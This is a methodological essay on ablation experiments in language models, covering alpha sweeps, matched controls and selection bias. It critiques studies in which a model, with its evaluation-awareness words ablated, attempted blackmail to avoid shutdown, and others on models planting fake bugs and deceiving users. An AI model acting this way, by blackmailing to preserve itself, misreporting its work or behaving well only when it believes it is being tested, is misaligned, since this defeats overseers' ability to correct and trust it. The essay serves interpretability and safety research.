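An ablation that is too weak can miss a real effect, and one that is too strong can produce a false one. Researchers seldom know the usable range of α beforehand, so a single value is a poor test. In an alpha sweep, they repeat the ablation at several values and record the intended and unintended effects at each. The results can show whether the behaviour changed before general damage began or only together with it.

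### The procedure

1. Fix the directions, layers and token positions, and define the target behaviour.
2. Choose the values of α, including 0 and several values close to it.
3. Run α = 0 and check that the output matches the unmodified model's.
4. Decide how much off-target change is acceptable, and use a separate set of prompts to find the largest α that stays within this limit.
5. On the main prompts, measure the target behaviour, unrelated tasks and the KL divergence at every value.
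6. At every value, also run a matched control, which is an ablation that changes the activations by the same amount but targets something else, such as an unrelated concept.

Only α should vary during the sweep. The light, medium and heavy J-space ablations by Gurnee and colleagues aren't an alpha sweep, because they differ only in the range of layers ablated. The heavier versions therefore also interfere with computations that the lighter ones leave alone. Their paper doesn't describe repeating any ablation at several values of α between 0 and 1.

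Keeping the directions fixed takes some care when the method picks the most active ones during the run. Weakening ten directions at one layer changes which ten are most active at the next, and that change depends on α, so the sweep varies the set of directions as well as the strength. Choosing the directions once, from an unmodified run, avoids this for the prompt tokens, but not for text the model writes during the test, because the runs soon produce different words.

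At α = 0 the formula returns the activation unchanged, so the KL divergence from the unmodified run should be zero, apart from rounding error. A larger value points to a bug or a side effect of the method. For example, if the code replaces each activation with a sparse autoencoder's approximation before suppressing a feature, the approximation error changes the output even at α = 0. This check can't detect a vector of the wrong length, since that error is also multiplied by zero. A second check at α = 1 can detect it, because the component along v should then be zero immediately after the ablation. If the model samples text at random, even unmodified runs will differ, and repeating the α = 0 run several times shows by how much.

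Values of α close to zero are useful because the response there is the easiest to predict. Since the KL divergence grows in proportion to α² for small changes, dividing it by α² should give a roughly constant number. If the divergence is 0.002 at α = 0.1, 0.008 at 0.2 and 0.080 at 0.4 (made-up numbers), the ratios are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, so the divergence stopped growing in proportion to α² somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, which a sweep starting at 0.5 would not show.

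How small α has to be depends on the number of layers. If ablating n layers leaves (1 − α)ⁿ of the component, as in the simple case above, α = 0.25 at 14 layers leaves only 1.8%, so a sweep over 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would compare four nearly complete removals. It is better to decide what fraction r of the component should remain and solve for α = 1 − r^(1/n):

| Fraction remaining | α for one layer | α for 14 layers |
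|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.094 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.152 |

The off-target limit might be a fall of at most 2 percentage points in accuracy on unrelated questions. Researchers should set it before they look at the target behaviour, because once they have seen a striking result at α = 0.75, they will be tempted to accept the damage there. The test also needs enough questions to detect a change that small, since 2 percentage points on 200 questions is only four answers.

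Accuracy can also miss changes that cancel out. If an ablation turns 30 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point although 5% of the answers changed. Counting the changed answers avoids this problem. Multiple-choice tests are too insensitive to be the only measure, so the limit should also cover the KL divergence on ordinary text or the quality of longer answers.

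The matched control needs to cover the same range of strengths because general damage rarely grows in proportion to α. Gurnee and colleagues ran a random-direction control for their J-space ablation only over the medium range of layers, so it can't show how much of the larger loss over the heavy range would also have occurred with random directions.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher ablates one concept direction at one layer and counts how often a model shows some target behaviour. The control is an equally large ablation along another concept's direction. All the numbers are invented:

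| α | Target behaviour | Target behaviour under control | Effect beyond control | Accuracy on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 90% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 69% | 14 points | 90% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 66% | 36 points | 89% |
| 0.75 | 12% | 52% | 40 points | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 35% | 30 points | 61% |

The result at α = 0.5 is stronger evidence than the result at α = 1, even though the behaviour almost disappeared at α = 1. At α = 0.5 the behaviour fell by 40 points, 36 more than with the control, and accuracy on unrelated tasks hardly changed. At α = 1 the control also removed half of the behaviour, so the effect beyond the control was only 30 points, and accuracy fell by 29 points.

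The largest effect beyond the control is at α = 0.75, where accuracy has fallen by 10 points. With a 2-point limit on that drop set in advance, the researcher would treat α = 0.5 as the main result and report the other values alongside it.

The result at α = 1 also depends heavily on how you correct for the control. If general damage removes a fixed number of points, the control's 35-point loss should be added back to the observed 5%, which gives 40%, or 57% of the original 70%. If general damage instead halves whatever remains of the behaviour, the observed 5% should be divided by the control's remaining 35%, which gives 14% of the original rate. So the loss specific to the concept could be 43% or 86%. At α = 0.5 the two corrections leave 49% and 45% of the original rate, so both support the conclusion that about half the behaviour depended on the ablated direction.

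With 200 prompts in each condition, the 36-point effect at α = 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so its 6-point advantage over the effect at α = 1 could be due to chance. The stronger reasons to choose α = 0.5 are the small losses under the control and on unrelated tasks.

If the researcher had run the control only at α = 0.5 and assumed the same 4-point loss at every α, they would have estimated the effect at α = 1 as 61 points instead of 30.

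### What the shape of the curve suggests

In the invented example, the behaviour falls by 15 points at α = 0.25, while the control and the unrelated tasks hardly change. An early, graded effect like this is the easiest to attribute to the ablated direction, because it appears while the intervention is still small. The effect doesn't prove that the concept itself was responsible, because a loss caused by overlapping vectors also begins near α = 0.

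A smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual prompts. If every prompt switches completely at its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the average falls in a straight line between those values even though no prompt changes gradually. An ablation study could keep sharp switches visible by plotting each prompt's results relative to its own threshold, as Gurnee and colleagues did for each trial when they varied the blend of two country names in the input.

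A flat stretch near zero may mean that the model doesn't use the concept, that it tolerates or repairs a small loss, or that the measure is too coarse. Looking at probabilities as well as answers helps with the last problem. If the probability of "8" falls steadily while "8" remains the top answer, the ablation is having an effect that the answers don't show.

A curve can also fall and then level off. If the behaviour drops from 70% to 40% by α = 0.5 and stays there up to α = 1, the remaining 40% probably has another source, such as the part of the concept outside the ablated direction.

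The answer can change suddenly even when the scores shift in proportion to α, as in the example with "Paris" and "Beijing", so a sudden jump is not necessarily a sign of damage. We can predict where the change should happen from the effect of small values of α. If "8" leads by 3 points and α = 0.1 reduces the lead by 0.5, the answer should change at about α = 0.6, and a change near that value needs no further explanation.

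A change at α = 0.2 would mean that the scores themselves responded disproportionately. This could be damage, or it could be the concept's real effect, since a model may treat a concept as either present or absent. Scores can also jump in long transcripts because one different word early on can redirect everything that follows.

A jump alone therefore doesn't refute a suppression claim. It becomes suspicious if the control jumps at the same α, if unrelated tasks get worse there, or if the new output no longer answers the question. Comparing prompts can also help. If the ablated component is responsible for the jump, the prompts where that component is largest should, other things being equal, switch at the lowest α.

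Sometimes the behaviour becomes rarer and then more common as α grows. The concept may affect the behaviour in two opposite ways, as in the experiment on naming and avoiding a concept, where ablating early layers and ablating late layers had opposite effects on avoidance. If an ablation covers both ranges of layers, one effect could dominate at low α and the other at high α. Sweeping each range separately would show this. The scoring can also cause a reversal. A badly damaged model might answer "yes" to every question, and if the researcher measures the behaviour by counting "yes" answers, it would seem to return.

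If the behaviour changes only once general damage has begun, as it did in the J-space ablation of Haiku 4.5, the sweep can't establish what the concept does. It also doesn't show that the concept is irrelevant, because a more accurate direction or a narrower range of layers might still separate the concept's effect from the damage.

### Scoring the effect and the damage together

Most published sweeps test steering, but they also have to weigh an intended effect against damage. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, uses a language model judge to rate separately whether a response contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. When one rating covered both the concept and the instruction, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. Fluency needs its own rating because a model could otherwise score well with fragments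 that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a person.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives each response 0, 1 or 2 on each question and combines the ratings by their harmonic mean:

combined score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5. A zero on any question makes the combined score zero, so a high concept rating can't make up for broken text. For a suppression test, the concept rating would have to be higher when the concept is absent, and the fluency rating would matter even more, because meaningless text usually lacks the concept too.

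The order of averaging can change the result. *Steering LLMs?* combines the ratings for each response and then averages over responses. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) first averages each rating over responses and then combines the averages. Suppose at some strength half the responses express the concept in broken text (2, 2, 0), and the other half are fluent but ignore the concept (0, 2, 2). The first method gives 0. The second gives 1.2, because the average ratings are 1, 2 and 1, even though no response was good. Mixtures like this are likely near a threshold, where some prompts have switched and others haven't.

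*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) plots the damage on each measure against how strongly the concept appears in the text, with one point for each steering strength. This makes methods comparable even if their strengths are on different scales. In the invented ablation example, such a plot would show that moving from α = 0 to 0.5 reduces the behaviour by 40 points and accuracy by 1, while moving from 0.75 to 1 reduces the behaviour by a further 7 points and accuracy by 19.

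The sweeps in *Steerable by Design* show how much the tradeoff between concept control and output quality can vary. Doubling the steering strength made Pythia-2.8B-SFT's quality score collapse. In a model pretrained to accept steering, doubling the strength from 3 to 6 raised the concept score by 0.94 and lowered the quality score by 0.11. The models differ in more than the steering method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect, but it shows that a large intended effect can occur without equally large damage.

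All these scores depend on the judge. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, AxBench compared its judge with five people who each rated 30 steered responses, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This suggests the judge is reliable on average, but 30 responses per person is a small sample for checking whether it is equally reliable at every strength. If it becomes more lenient or harsher as the text breaks down, the curve will have the wrong shape.

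### The bias from reporting the best point

A sweep also gives researchers several chances to find an effect that isn't there. Suppose neither the ablation nor the control changes a behaviour that occurs 70% of the time, and a researcher tests four values of α with 200 prompts in each condition. Chance alone gives each difference from the control a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. The largest of the four differences in the expected direction will average almost 5 points, and there is a 19% chance that at least one of the four passes the usual 5% significance test. Trying five ranges of layers as well makes 20 combinations and raises that chance to 64%. These figures assume independent tests. Using the same prompts in every condition usually reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

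Averaging over many concepts doesn't remove the bias either if the researcher picks the best strength separately for each one. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) did this for ten concepts, with seven strengths for each of two steering methods. It reports the average of the best combined scores and, separately, the average of the best concept scores. For one of the methods, HARP, these averages were 0.20 and 0.78. Each of the ten maxima tends to be too high, so their average does too. The best strength may also differ between the two scores, so there may be no single setting at which HARP achieves both averages.

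Choosing the most favourable strength also makes a negative result stronger, because the method fails even with that advantage. The other method steered with sparse-autoencoder features, and its combined score was zero at every strength for nine of the ten concepts.

In their experiment on injected thoughts, Gurnee and colleagues also charted the highest reporting rate that each kind of vector reached at any injection strength. This probably inflates all the rates. One of their conclusions was that the part of a concept outside the J-space seldom leads to a report. Inflated rates make this harder to show, but that part did poorly even at its most favourable strength.

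The remedy is to choose α on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* tests 12 strengths, using five instructions per concept to choose one and the remaining five to evaluate it. Chance may still favour a poor strength, especially with so few instructions, but the chance results that favoured it don't bias the evaluation. The evaluation prompts must not be mere rewordings of the first set, since those would share many of its peculiarities.

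If a researcher chooses the α with the largest fall in the target behaviour, the ablation will often be damaging. In the invented example, this rule would select α = 1. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't prevent the problem, because the damage will reappear on them. A better rule is to consider only values of α within the off-target limit, and choose either the largest or the one whose effect most exceeds the control's.

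The report should still show the full curve with its uncertainty. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* estimates that uncertainty by resampling the concepts 5,000 times with replacement and recalculating the results each time. Each sample uses the same concepts at all strengths, so variation between concepts doesn't obscure the differences between strengths. But the 95% intervals apply to one point at a time, so they don't correct for picking the best point after seeing the curve.

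### Partial suppression compared with full removal

Fereidouni and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on removing less, though they didn't vary a constant α. They compared four kinds of partial suppression with setting units to zero. One of the four is their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), in which the amount of suppression varies. They use α for the fraction that remains, so their α = 0 means complete removal.

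When they applied the methods to sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, full removal was the least selective of the five in 36 of 40 comparisons. For parts of speech, its selectivity in accuracy was zero with all four autoencoders, which means that accuracy on the target concept fell no more than it did on the others. The results for the model's original units were more mixed (selectivity is the extra fall in accuracy on the target concept):

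| Concepts | Selectivity, APP | Selectivity, full removal | Rise in perplexity, APP | Rise in perplexity, full removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 22.4 points | 11.5 points | 0.6 | 22.9 |
| News topics | 34.7 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 16.9 |
| Emotions | 5.1 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 17.4 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 11.3 | 16.9 | 0.1 | 10.9 |
| Types of named entity | 7.9 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 23.6 |

Full removal was more selective than APP for encyclopedia topics and named entities, but it also damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text far more. The selectivity score doesn't measure that damage because it compares only concepts within the same dataset. Measuring off-target effects only on closely related concepts could therefore make the more destructive method look better.

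Full removal and APP also differ in more than strength, because full removal acts only on highly active units, while APP can adjust any unit in the layer. Range masking, another partial method, comes closer to a fair comparison. It also acts on highly active units, but suppresses them only when their values are typical of the target concept. For encyclopedia topics and named entities, it was about as selective as full removal, at 16.8 and 13.5 points, and raised perplexity by only 0.7 and 2.0. Most of the damage from full removal was therefore avoidable in these two cases. But range masking changes when a value is suppressed, not what fraction of it is removed, so a lower constant α might not bring the same benefit.

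## What a valid suppression result must show, tested on two published experiments

A well-chosen α limits the damage from an ablation, but it doesn't show that the ablation removed the right concept. Showing this requires several separate measurements, and research on erasing knowledge from language models offers a template for them.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced an erasure method called PISCES, which edits a model's weights instead of its activations. Each MLP layer adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream. PISCES splits these vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, sets the features that belong to the unwanted concept to negative values, and rebuilds the vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter and baseball, from two open models and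 measured four outcomes:

- Efficacy is the loss of accuracy on 50 open questions about the concept.
- Specificity is the accuracy that remains on similar subjects (such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the concept is Harry Potter) and on MMLU.
- Coherence is how well the model still follows 50 everyday instructions, according to a language model judge.
- Robustness is how little of the lost accuracy returns when they retrain the edited model on text about the concept from which they have removed the test answers.

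They tried 100 settings for each method and chose among them on questions that they kept separate from the test. These are some of the results, as percentages of the unedited model's score:

| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Coherence | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
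| Llama-3.1-8b-it, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8b-it, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |

On Gemma, PISCES and ELM (a fine-tuning method) left about the same amount of knowledge about the erased concepts. But ELM reduced accuracy on similar subjects by almost half, while it reduced the MMLU score by only 11%. Anyone who measured specificity with MMLU alone would have missed most of this damage. On Llama, PISCES and RMU looked equally good before the retraining, but it brought accuracy back to 93% of its original level with RMU and to 65% with PISCES.

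PISCES can push features below zero because erasure only has to produce a model that lacks the knowledge. A suppression claim requires more than a successful removal, because it is about how the unmodified model produces its behaviour.

### Eight conditions for a suppression claim

Some of the conditions below come from published practice, and the others follow from the ways an ablation can mislead. A result that fails one of them usually still supports a weaker claim.

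| Condition | Basis | What survives if the result fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers state the vectors, α, layers, positions and method of subtraction | Argument: the same α can be mild or severe | Some intervention on these vectors changed the behaviour |
| A test that doesn't use the ablated vectors confirms the removal | Erasure research, including the retraining test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues | The behaviour depends on these directions, whatever they encode |
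| The effect appears at a gentle dose | Argument, with some support from experiments on partial suppression | The behaviour doesn't withstand a large disturbance that includes this concept |
| The effect exceeds that of matched controls | Other experiments by Gurnee and colleagues | Disturbing the model changes the behaviour |
| Off-target change stays within a limit chosen beforehand | The specificity tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues; the advance limit is an argument | The behaviour changed along with other abilities |
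| Blocked words can't explain the result | The exemption of likely next tokens by Gurnee and colleagues | The model says certain words less often |
| Restoring the concept restores the behaviour | Argument; clamping uses a similar idea | Loss of the concept is one possible cause among several |
| The result holds for new prompts and other word lists | Separate test questions in Gur-Arieh and colleagues; the extension to word lists is an argument | The result describes these prompts and this list |

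A non-significant difference does not show that off-target change stayed within its limit. Suppose the limit is a fall in accuracy of 2 percentage points, and the ablation turns six of 200 unrelated answers from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 1 point, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The difference is not significant, but the true fall could be 4 points. The ablation passes only if the whole interval lies below 2 points, which would take about 2,000 questions if the answers changed in the same proportions.

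Adding back exactly what the ablation subtracted, at the same place, restores any behaviour, whatever the vector encoded, so it can't show that the concept mattered. A better test keeps the ablation running and reintroduces the concept in another way. For example, a researcher could build a second direction for the concept from contrasting prompts, remove its overlap with the ablated vectors, and add it to the activations. If the behaviour returns, and an equally large unrelated direction doesn't bring it back, removing the concept probably caused the change. If the behaviour doesn't return, the test is inconclusive, because later layers may not use the concept in that form.

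### Evaluation awareness in a blackmail scenario

Anthropic claims that a model behaved well partly because it recognized that a scenario was staged. The claim comes from an ablation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While the model reads them, the J-lens shows words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

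Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition was keeping the model from blackmail. They ablated the J-lens vectors of 28 tokens in the workspace layers, at every token position. The list includes "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark", "simulation", "dummy" and "testing", along with fragments such as "hypoth" and "evalu". They sampled 30 responses to each of six prompts, with and without the ablation:

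| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model still refused in the large majority of ablated responses, but on ethical grounds rather than because it had recognized a test. Gurnee and colleagues therefore describe evaluation awareness as a partial cause of the good conduct. They also note that the result agrees with earlier findings that evaluation awareness inhibits misaligned actions.

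The rise in blackmail is stronger evidence than the loss of some ability would be. To attempt blackmail, the model has to connect the affair with the shutdown and write a usable threat, and random damage rarely produces such behavior. But the ablation could have increased blackmail through some effect other than removing evaluation awareness.

#### Blocked words

The fall from 71% to 3% is weak evidence that the model stopped recognizing the test. The ablation covered the late workspace layers, where removing a concept's vector mainly makes the word harder to say, and it targeted words that the model would use to call the scenario artificial. Gurnee and colleagues exempt likely next tokens when they ablate the whole J-space, but they describe no such exemption here. The unmodified model's reasoning typically opens by calling the situation a test of its ethics. "Test" isn't on the list of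 ablated words, so the ablation didn't block it directly, but its vector probably overlaps with the one for "testing".

Blocking words could contribute to a blackmail threat, though it can't produce one by itself. In the unmodified runs, the sentence that identifies the test is part of the text the model reads as it continues reasoning, and may steer it towards refusal. If the ablation only keeps the model from writing that sentence, blackmail could increase even though the model still recognizes that the scenario is staged. Ablating only while the model reads the emails, and not while it writes, would separate this explanation from a loss of recognition. So would inserting the missing sentence into the ablated model's reasoning and checking whether it still attempts blackmail.

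In 29% of the unmodified runs, or about 52 responses, the model didn't state that the scenario was a test, and none of these responses attempted blackmail. If the model hadn't recognized the test in any of them, and if unawareness led to blackmail at the 7% rate seen under ablation, there should have been about four attempts. The chance of seeing none would be about 2%, assuming the responses are independent. The model may have silently recognized the test in many of these runs, as Gurnee and colleagues would expect. Alternatively, the ablation may have done something beyond removing the recognition. Comparing the J-lens readouts of these 52 responses with those of the other 128 could help to decide between the two explanations.

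#### What the 28 words stand for

The word list covers more than evaluation awareness. A person can send a fake email outside any evaluation, and an evaluation can use realistic material. Gurnee and colleagues interpret some of these words differently in other experiments. They include "fake" in their list of deception-related words when they look for dishonest intentions in a model that has learned to cheat on coding tasks. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one, "fake" appeared in the readout as the model began to plant the bug.

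"Fictional" also ranks high when Sonnet 4.5 plays a character other than Claude. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model is marking its next response as a departure from its usual conduct. If they are right, ablating "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail scenario may also weaken the model's representation of its own plan as dishonest or out of character, which could increase blackmail without any change in evaluation awareness.

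Splitting the list would test this. One ablation could remove "benchmark", "simulation", "testing" and "evalu", and another "fake", "faker", "fals" and "sham", with the total change kept equal. If blackmail increases only when the words for falsity are removed, evaluation awareness is the wrong name for what the experiment removed. In the erasure experiments, Gur-Arieh and colleagues similarly found that PISCES erased a concept more thoroughly when the features matched it exactly than when they stood for something broader, such as sports instead of baseball. The correlation between this match and the accuracy that remained after erasure was −0.72, though over only eleven concepts.

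Some independent evidence suggests that the words track evaluation awareness. Gurnee and colleagues computed a score for Opus 4.6 from the J-lens readings of "fictional" and "simulation" and compared it with a method that translates activations into sentences. A language model flagged the positions where those sentences described the situation as a test. When a flagged position is paired with an unflagged one, the flagged position has the higher J-lens score 85% of the time.

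The association is clear but not close. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch half of the flagged positions would also catch about 7% of the rest. The other method flagged only 0.2% of positions, so most positions above the threshold would be ones it had not flagged for evaluation awareness. One reason, according to Gurnee and colleagues, is that "fictional" might also become active in a real conversation about novels. Ablating at every position removes these other uses too.

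#### Strength and controls

Gurnee and colleagues give no α for this ablation, which suggests that they removed the vectors completely. They report no weaker version, narrower range of layers or shorter list. They also don't say whether they subtracted the vectors separately or projected out everything the vectors span. This matters because many of the 28 tokens on the list are near-duplicates, such as "Experiment", "experiments", "experimental" and "experi". If each pair of these four vectors had a cosine of 0.8 (a made-up figure), subtracting them separately would act like α = 3.4 on what they share. That would do more than stop the model from recognizing an experiment. It would push the model towards treating the situation as the opposite of one. Gurnee and colleagues observe that the ablated model treats the shutdown as a genuine threat, which could result from either losing the concept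 or reversing it.

The experiment also lacks a matched control, although Gurnee and colleagues used controls of equal size when they ablated a concept the model was trying to avoid and when they asked models about their experience. A suitable control would ablate 28 other tokens from the same readouts, perhaps words about email and office life, and change the activations by the same amount. It would need many responses because blackmail stayed rare. If the control had led to blackmail in just 5 of 180 responses, the difference from 13 would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

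Even without a control, the count of 13 is less certain than it seems. If the responses were independent, a split as uneven as 13 to 0 would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 experiments. But responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, and there were only six prompts. If blackmail became more common on all six, a simple test that counts each prompt once gives a probability of about 3%. If it became more common on three and stayed at zero on the rest, the same test gives 25%. Gurnee and colleagues plot a rate for each prompt but discuss only the total.

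The baseline of zero is also uncertain. With no attempts in 180 independent responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Gurnee and colleagues' claim that the unmodified model conceals the propensity entirely is therefore too strong.

The choice of words makes the result depend even more on these prompts. Gurnee and colleagues took every token that reached the J-lens top 20 somewhere in the same six prompts, then kept those that clearly referred to artificiality. They didn't select words for their effect on blackmail, which would have biased the result much more, but the list may still fit these emails better than it would fit another scenario. Choosing the words on five prompts and testing them on the sixth, with each prompt left out in turn, would reduce this problem, and testing them on a different scenario would be more rigorous.

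#### Other ways to reduce evaluation awareness

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed a single sparse-autoencoder feature on the blackmail prompt. The feature is most active on technical prose that the model seems to take for fabrication, such as hoax papers, and its J-lens readout includes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". With the feature suppressed, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 responses, down from 28 of 50. This narrower intervention makes it more likely that a sense of fabrication leads the model to call the scenario a test. But the feature's readout and the token list both include "fake", so the two results aren't fully independent. Gurnee and colleagues also don't report how often the model attempted blackmail after this suppression.

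Rewriting the prompts avoids ablation. In tests on Opus 4.6, Gurnee and colleagues removed signs of artificiality from prompts in eleven evaluation suites while keeping the task the same. The J-lens score for evaluation awareness fell on all eleven, significantly so on eight in statistical tests. They report only the score for this experiment, not whether the model behaved worse. If more realistic blackmail prompts led to more blackmail in an unmodified model, that would be good evidence that the ablation revealed an existing tendency; if they didn't, the ablation might have created the behaviour. A more realistic email may also make the threat of shutdown more vivid, which would confound the result.

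For now, the result supports a narrower claim than the one about evaluation awareness. Sonnet 4.5 occasionally resorted to blackmail after a group of words about artificiality and falsity was removed from its workspace, in a scenario where the unmodified model never did so in 180 responses. An auditor has reason to take this seriously, whatever the mechanism, because it shows that good behaviour on this test doesn't guarantee good behaviour after a change to the model's internal state.

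### Ethical concepts that training put into the J-space

In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues compared two versions of Haiku 4.5, which gave them a control that the blackmail study lacks. They had trained one version to reflect on its conduct. They interrupted partly completed tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained the model to answer in line with Anthropic's published principles for Claude. They trained only on the answers, not on the tasks.

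They then tested both versions without asking for any reflection. One benchmark has 27 transcripts in which an agent failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. The model under test takes over and must write a progress summary. The other benchmark has 100 role-plays in which the system prompt contains a deceptive instruction, such as overstating a client's legal risk to increase fees. The model gave five responses to each case, and a language model scored them from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

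The trained version was much more honest on both benchmarks. In its J-space, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more active while it read the test prompts. Gurnee and colleagues selected the words that had increased most and kept those on a prepared list of terms about ethics and reflection. This left 176 tokens for the fabrication benchmark and 63 for the deception benchmark. They ablated these tokens' vectors in the workspace layers of both versions:

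| Benchmark | Version of Haiku 4.5 | Before ablation | After ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Untrained | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fabrication | Trained to reflect | 0.07 | 0.22 | +0.15 |
| Deception | Untrained | 0.38 | 0.48 | +0.10 |
| Deception | Trained to reflect | 0.05 | 0.23 | +0.18 |

On the fabrication benchmark, the gap between the two versions shrank from 0.18 to 0.03, so the ablation removed about five-sixths of the improvement. On the deception benchmark, the trained version's score rose by 0.18 after the ablation, but the untrained version's also rose by 0.10. The gap therefore shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, and about three-quarters of the improvement remained.

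In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe the training as reshaping the contents of the J-space "specifically and directly". The deception result only partly supports this. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the trained behaviour in that experiment seems to depend on J-space content outside their list, or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

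#### Could general damage explain the scores?

Even the net effect of 0.08 may not be specific to the ethical concepts. The ablation might move any model part of the way towards a damaged state with its own dishonesty score. On the deception benchmark, moving both versions 24% of the way towards a score of 0.79 would reproduce all four numbers. A score that high would mean that the damaged model usually follows the deceptive instruction. This is plausible, because a model that has lost some of its ability to evaluate an instruction might simply follow it.

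The fabrication scores are harder to explain this way. Both versions would have to move 83% of the way towards 0.25, which happens to be exactly the untrained version's starting score. The result is therefore much better evidence that the ablation undid something the training had added.

The ablation could still have undone the effect of reflection training for an unspecific reason. Behaviour from recent fine-tuning may be more fragile than the rest, so that almost any large disturbance returns the model to its earlier behaviour. Comparison with the untrained version can't rule this out, because that version has no reflection training to undo. The ablation also probably disturbed the untrained version less, since the researchers chose words that had become more active through training.

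A control inside the trained version would address both problems. Many words must have become more active without appearing on the prepared list of ethical terms. Ablating those words, with the same total change to the activations, would show whether the ethical words matter more than other results of the training. Gurnee and colleagues report neither this control nor a weaker ablation. They also combined the words from all workspace layers into one list and ablated the whole list at each of those layers, so a word that had become more active at only one layer was ablated at all of them.

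#### Confessions and blocked words

Blocked words are a particular risk on the fabrication benchmark, where most of the improvement came from the model reporting the planted bug more openly. Before training, its summaries often made the fabrication clear only to a careful reader, while afterwards the model more often admitted the fabrication outright. An outright admission is likely to use words such as "honestly", "truth" and "transparent", which were all among the words that increased most. The ablation may therefore have made an admission harder to write without stopping the model from weighing honesty.

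The untrained version's unchanged score is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because that version made fewer outright admissions that ablation could remove. Limiting the ablation to the early workspace layers would preserve more of the model's ability to say these words. One could also replace the written summary with a choice that doesn't require them, such as whether to file the planted bug in a bug tracker or delete it. If the ablated model filed the bug more often, the ablation would have changed its honesty and not just its vocabulary.

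#### The remaining difference of 0.03

Gurnee and colleagues write that the ablation brought the trained version back to the untrained version's level on the fabrication benchmark, but the small remaining difference of 0.03 doesn't show that the two are equal. The scores come from 27 transcripts, and five summaries of the same transcript are not independent cases. If the difference between the two versions had a standard deviation of 0.2 across transcripts (a made-up figure), the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.11. In that case, anywhere from none to about 60% of the improvement could have survived the ablation.

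The ablated words also came from the same prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used to score honesty, so the lists may suit these benchmarks better than others. Swapping the lists would test this with materials they already have. If the 176 words from the fabrication benchmark reduced honesty on the deception benchmark as much as the 63 words selected there, and the reverse also held, the training would seem to have installed a general set of ethical concepts. If each list worked only on its own benchmark, the words would be closer to a description of how the trained model responds to those prompts.
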